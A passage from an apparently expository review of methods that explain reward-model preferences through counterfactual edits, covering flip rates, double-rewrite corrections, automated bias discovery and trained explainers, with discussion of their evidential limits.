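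Most of this advantage comes from the rejected responses. In the helpfulness data, the new method found a counterfactual for 98 per cent of them, compared with 14 and 23 per cent for the other methods. For chosen responses, the other methods did better, at 97 and 84 per cent compared with 81. Almost any change can make a good response worse, but improving a bad one takes a deliberate edit, and only the new method's instructions asked for improvements. The new method can find ranking reversals, but these figures don't measure how well the reversals explain the ranking.

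### From single edits to a picture of the model

Jiang and colleagues summarise a reward model's behaviour with a preference flip rate for each attribute, the share of comparisons in which the edit for that attribute reverses the ranking. They sampled 500 comparisons from each dataset, kept those that all three reward models ranked the same way, and gave the models identical edits.

Two of the models had the same architecture but different training data, which allowed a useful check on the method. Of the two, only v2 had been trained on the harmlessness dataset. On edits to the chosen responses in that dataset, v2 was most sensitive to changes in harmlessness, avoidance of an answer, private information and neutrality. Its ranking of the attributes correlated weakly with those of the other two models (rank correlations of 0.16 and 0.10), whose rankings were similar to each other (0.68).

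Flip rates for chosen and rejected responses were mostly unrelated, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.49. So even if an insult makes a good response lose, politeness may not make a bad one win.

The method also chooses examples to show people. It ranks the attributes by how far each edit moves the score in a single comparison, then selects the comparison whose ranking best matches the overall one. In one example, used for two models, the chosen response declines to reveal who owns a phone number and the rejected one tries to find out. The five most damaging edits for the first model all reversed its ranking of the responses, but only two of the five for v2 did so, those for sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v2's preference has a more trustworthy basis. The number of reversals is weak evidence for this, because a model that gives the original responses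 similar scores will reverse its ranking more easily. The order of the attributes is more informative. Appropriateness was among the five most damaging edits only for the first model, and harmlessness only for v2.

The researchers also found an unexpected fault by looking at individual edits. In one comparison, inserting "the hell" into a response raised its score. They collected 110 cases in which GPT-4o had made a similar edit to responses such as "What do you mean?" and tested five reward models on them. The worst model scored the rude version higher in 75 per cent of cases, and the best, then among the leading models on a standard benchmark, did so in 15 per cent. This is the paper's most convincing result, because the insertion is so small that little else could have changed the score.

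### Whether an edit changes only one thing

Most edits were much larger. The average edit distance was 0.65 in the harmlessness data and 0.31 in HelpSteer2. If these values are shares of a response's length, as seems likely, edits to the shorter harmlessness responses affected more than half of the words on average. GPT-4o was told to change the named attribute and also to make the edited response better or worse overall than the other response, so an edit for clarity could also change the accuracy.

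In an example about betting on dog fights, edits for five attributes (appropriateness, correctness, harmlessness, neutrality and relevance) all improved the rejected response by mentioning that such betting is illegal. The score rose each time, but because the edits shared this change, the five results are closer to one finding than to five. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reuses the editing prompts to search for counterfactual responses, so it may have the same problem.

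Reber, Richardson and colleagues (*RATE*, 2024) measured how unintended changes to a text can distort test results. They added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o usually corrected the spelling as well. In one case, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest, if the spelling corrections were ignored, that the reward model penalises opening vowels by 2 points.

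Their solution is to rewrite the response a second time, restoring the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites. For a response y that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

where R is the score and Re(y, 0) and Re(y, 1) are rewrites without and with the attribute. The second rewrite of the film review began with a vowel again but still had correct spelling, and its score stayed at −5.6. The estimated effect of the vowel was therefore zero. Across many reviews, the estimate from a single rewrite became more wrong as the researchers added more mistakes, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

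The correction works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. It works on average, so a particular pair may still differ in ways other than the attribute, which matters if someone reads that pair as an explanation. Reber and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as a complement to Jiang and colleagues' explanations of individual comparisons.

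*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also uses a second rewrite to correct its pairs. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instead use three language models from different companies to make the edits, since a result that holds for all three is less likely to be caused by how one model edits. Their system proposes biases, tests them on edited pairs, and develops variations of the most promising ones. They count an attribute as a bias if adding it raises the average score but a separate AI judge usually prefers the response without it.

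Wang and colleagues tested 17 candidate biases in a leading reward model, and 10 passed the final test. The most surprising was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it after trying spelling mistakes and repeated words, which both lowered the score. They also found that invented details in answers about fictitious events raised the score by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred those answers only 16 per cent of the time. The system had proposed a narrower bias, towards quotations attributed to officials. Finding an edit that affects the score therefore doesn't always give the best description of the bias.

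### Training a model to state the reasons

A fixed list of attributes rules out many possible reasons, and testing the whole list requires 30 edits per comparison. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead train a language model to write the reasons. Given the prompt, both responses and which one scored higher, this explainer writes short reasons such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

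The training has two stages. First, GPT-4o writes reasons for 4,825 pairs of responses and the explainer learns to imitate them. Then the explainer writes candidate reasons for 4,000 pairs, and another language model tests each reason with two edits:

- ADD introduces or strengthens the property in the lower-scored response, which should raise its score.
- REMOVE takes away or weakens the property in the higher-scored response, which should lower its score.

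A reason passes if both scores move in the expected direction, even if the ranking doesn't flip. In the wine example, the reason might be "Recommends cold water." Adding this to the rejected response raises its score from 0.5 to 1.1. If deleting "with cold" from the chosen response lowered its score from 2.0 to 1.7, the reason would pass, even though both edits are semifactuals. The researchers then train the explainer to make passing reasons more likely and failing ones less likely.

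He and colleagues evaluate the explainer in three ways. Counterfactual faithfulness is the share of reasons that pass the ADD test, the REMOVE test, or both. For mechanism quality, an AI judge gives the reasons between 0 and 2 points for distinguishing the two responses, for being neither too broad nor too narrow, and for describing the difference in the right direction. For preference prediction, a judge sees one reason and both responses in random order and picks the response that should score higher if the reason were the only criterion.

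The table shows results for the reward model FsfairX, based on 300 new pairs of responses with three reasons each. The explainer is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model.

| Source of the reasons | ADD | REMOVE | Both | Quality, out of 2 | Preference prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% | 0.75 | 74.47% |
| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% | 1.29 | 74.56% |
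| Qwen3-4B after the first stage | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% | 1.33 | 73.56% |
| Qwen3-4B after both stages | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% | 1.65 | 91.56% |

After the first stage, the small model was about as good as GPT-4o, its teacher. The improvement came from the second stage, which used the reward model's own scores. With two other reward models, the same explainer passed both tests for 41 and 43 per cent of reasons, compared with 35 and 38 per cent for GPT-4o. These leads are smaller, but the one with the second of these reward models held up in three separate training runs.

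The comparison with Jiang and colleagues' method is less fair. GPT-4o picked three of the 15 attributes for each pair, and the researchers treated these as reasons. But an attribute such as "verbosity" doesn't indicate whether the reward model favours longer or shorter responses, and the original method was designed to test this.

### What the failures mean

Just over half of the trained explainer's reasons failed at least one test on FsfairX. The published percentages imply that about 17 per cent passed only ADD, 10 per cent passed only REMOVE, and 25 per cent passed neither.

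Some of these reasons are presumably wrong. The high score for preference prediction doesn't rule this out, because a reason can describe a real difference between two responses that doesn't affect the reward. For example, if mentioning Paris has no effect on the reward but only the higher-reward response mentions it, a judge given the reason "mentions Paris" will still pick the right response.

The test itself may cause other failures. Before editing, a language model checks whether the property is clearly present in one response and weaker or absent in the other, and the editor can decline if no small edit would work. The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 900, the total number of reasons, so reasons that never reached the editing stage probably count as failures. A property may also help one response but not another. For example, a closing summary might improve a long explanation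 but add nothing to a one-line answer.

Passing is not conclusive either, because the tests measure only the direction of the change in score. If every edit had an equal and independent chance of raising or lowering the score, a quarter of irrelevant reasons would pass both tests. In one of He and colleagues' examples, removing a closing request for clarification lowered the score from 4.625 to 4.312, which counts as much as a drop of several points.

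Unintended changes can affect the results too. He and colleagues compare each edit with the original response, without the second rewrite that Reber and colleagues use. The film review experiment used the same FsfairX model, so correcting the spelling alone can raise the model's scores. An editor that tidied every response would make ADD easier to pass and REMOVE harder, so passing both would still be meaningful. But if additions tended to improve a response in other ways and removals left awkward gaps, a reason could pass both tests even if the named property didn't matter.

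In one example, the question is "Why can cattle fly?" and one response is better because it answers directly before giving context. The ADD edit put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the other response, and its score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. That response had confusingly mentioned that cattle have wings or the ability to fly, so the new sentence made it more accurate as well as more direct.

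Two AI judges gave the edits an average rating above 9 out of 10 for making the intended change and preserving the rest. One judge was the model that made the edits, but the other gave similar ratings. The ratings don't show whether small unintended changes affected the reward model's score, which the second rewrite is meant to correct for.

### Faithfulness and human understanding

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor He and colleagues report a study with people. Their experiments test whether edits change a reward model's scores, and language models do most of the judging. The preference prediction test comes closest to testing understanding, but the judge is given a reason written for the same two responses it is comparing. It doesn't have to apply what it has learned to a new prompt, whereas the participants who predicted a robot's route had to do so on a new map.

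Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, do test explanations on new cases, though again with an AI judge. Their method, developed at OpenAI, trains a language model to write a rubric, a list of grading criteria, so that a judge following it agrees with the reward model as often as possible. For a reward model based on the preferences of ordinary chat users, agreement on unseen pairs reached about 76 per cent. The rubric showed that the reward model gave high scores to concrete content such as code and lists even when it contained minor errors. Because the method uses no contrasting edits, it can't separate what affects the score from what merely correlates with it. For example, if confident responses also tend to be accurate, a rubric that rewards confidence could agree with a reward model that responds only to accuracy.

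In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people compared 100 pairs of responses for each suspected bias, and the researchers measured how often the reward model disagreed with the majority. This shows where the model departs from human preferences, but not whether seeing the pairs helps anyone predict the model's preferences.

Explanations can also be useful without a person having to understand them. He and colleagues collected reasons that passed both edits in cases where a reward model disagreed with human preferences. They added the corresponding superficial properties to rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep ranking those responses lower. On a benchmark of such flaws, FsfairX's score rose from 70.2 to 77.8 per cent, compared with 74.8 per cent after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

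A person would have more trouble using the general description that He and colleagues produced for another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They condensed reasons from 100 pairs into 15 patterns. One pattern is that the model favours plain answers with little digression, and another is that it favours answers that add background and wider implications. Both may be true for different prompts, but the list gives no weights or conditions, so a reader can't tell whether a short answer or a longer one with more background would score higher.
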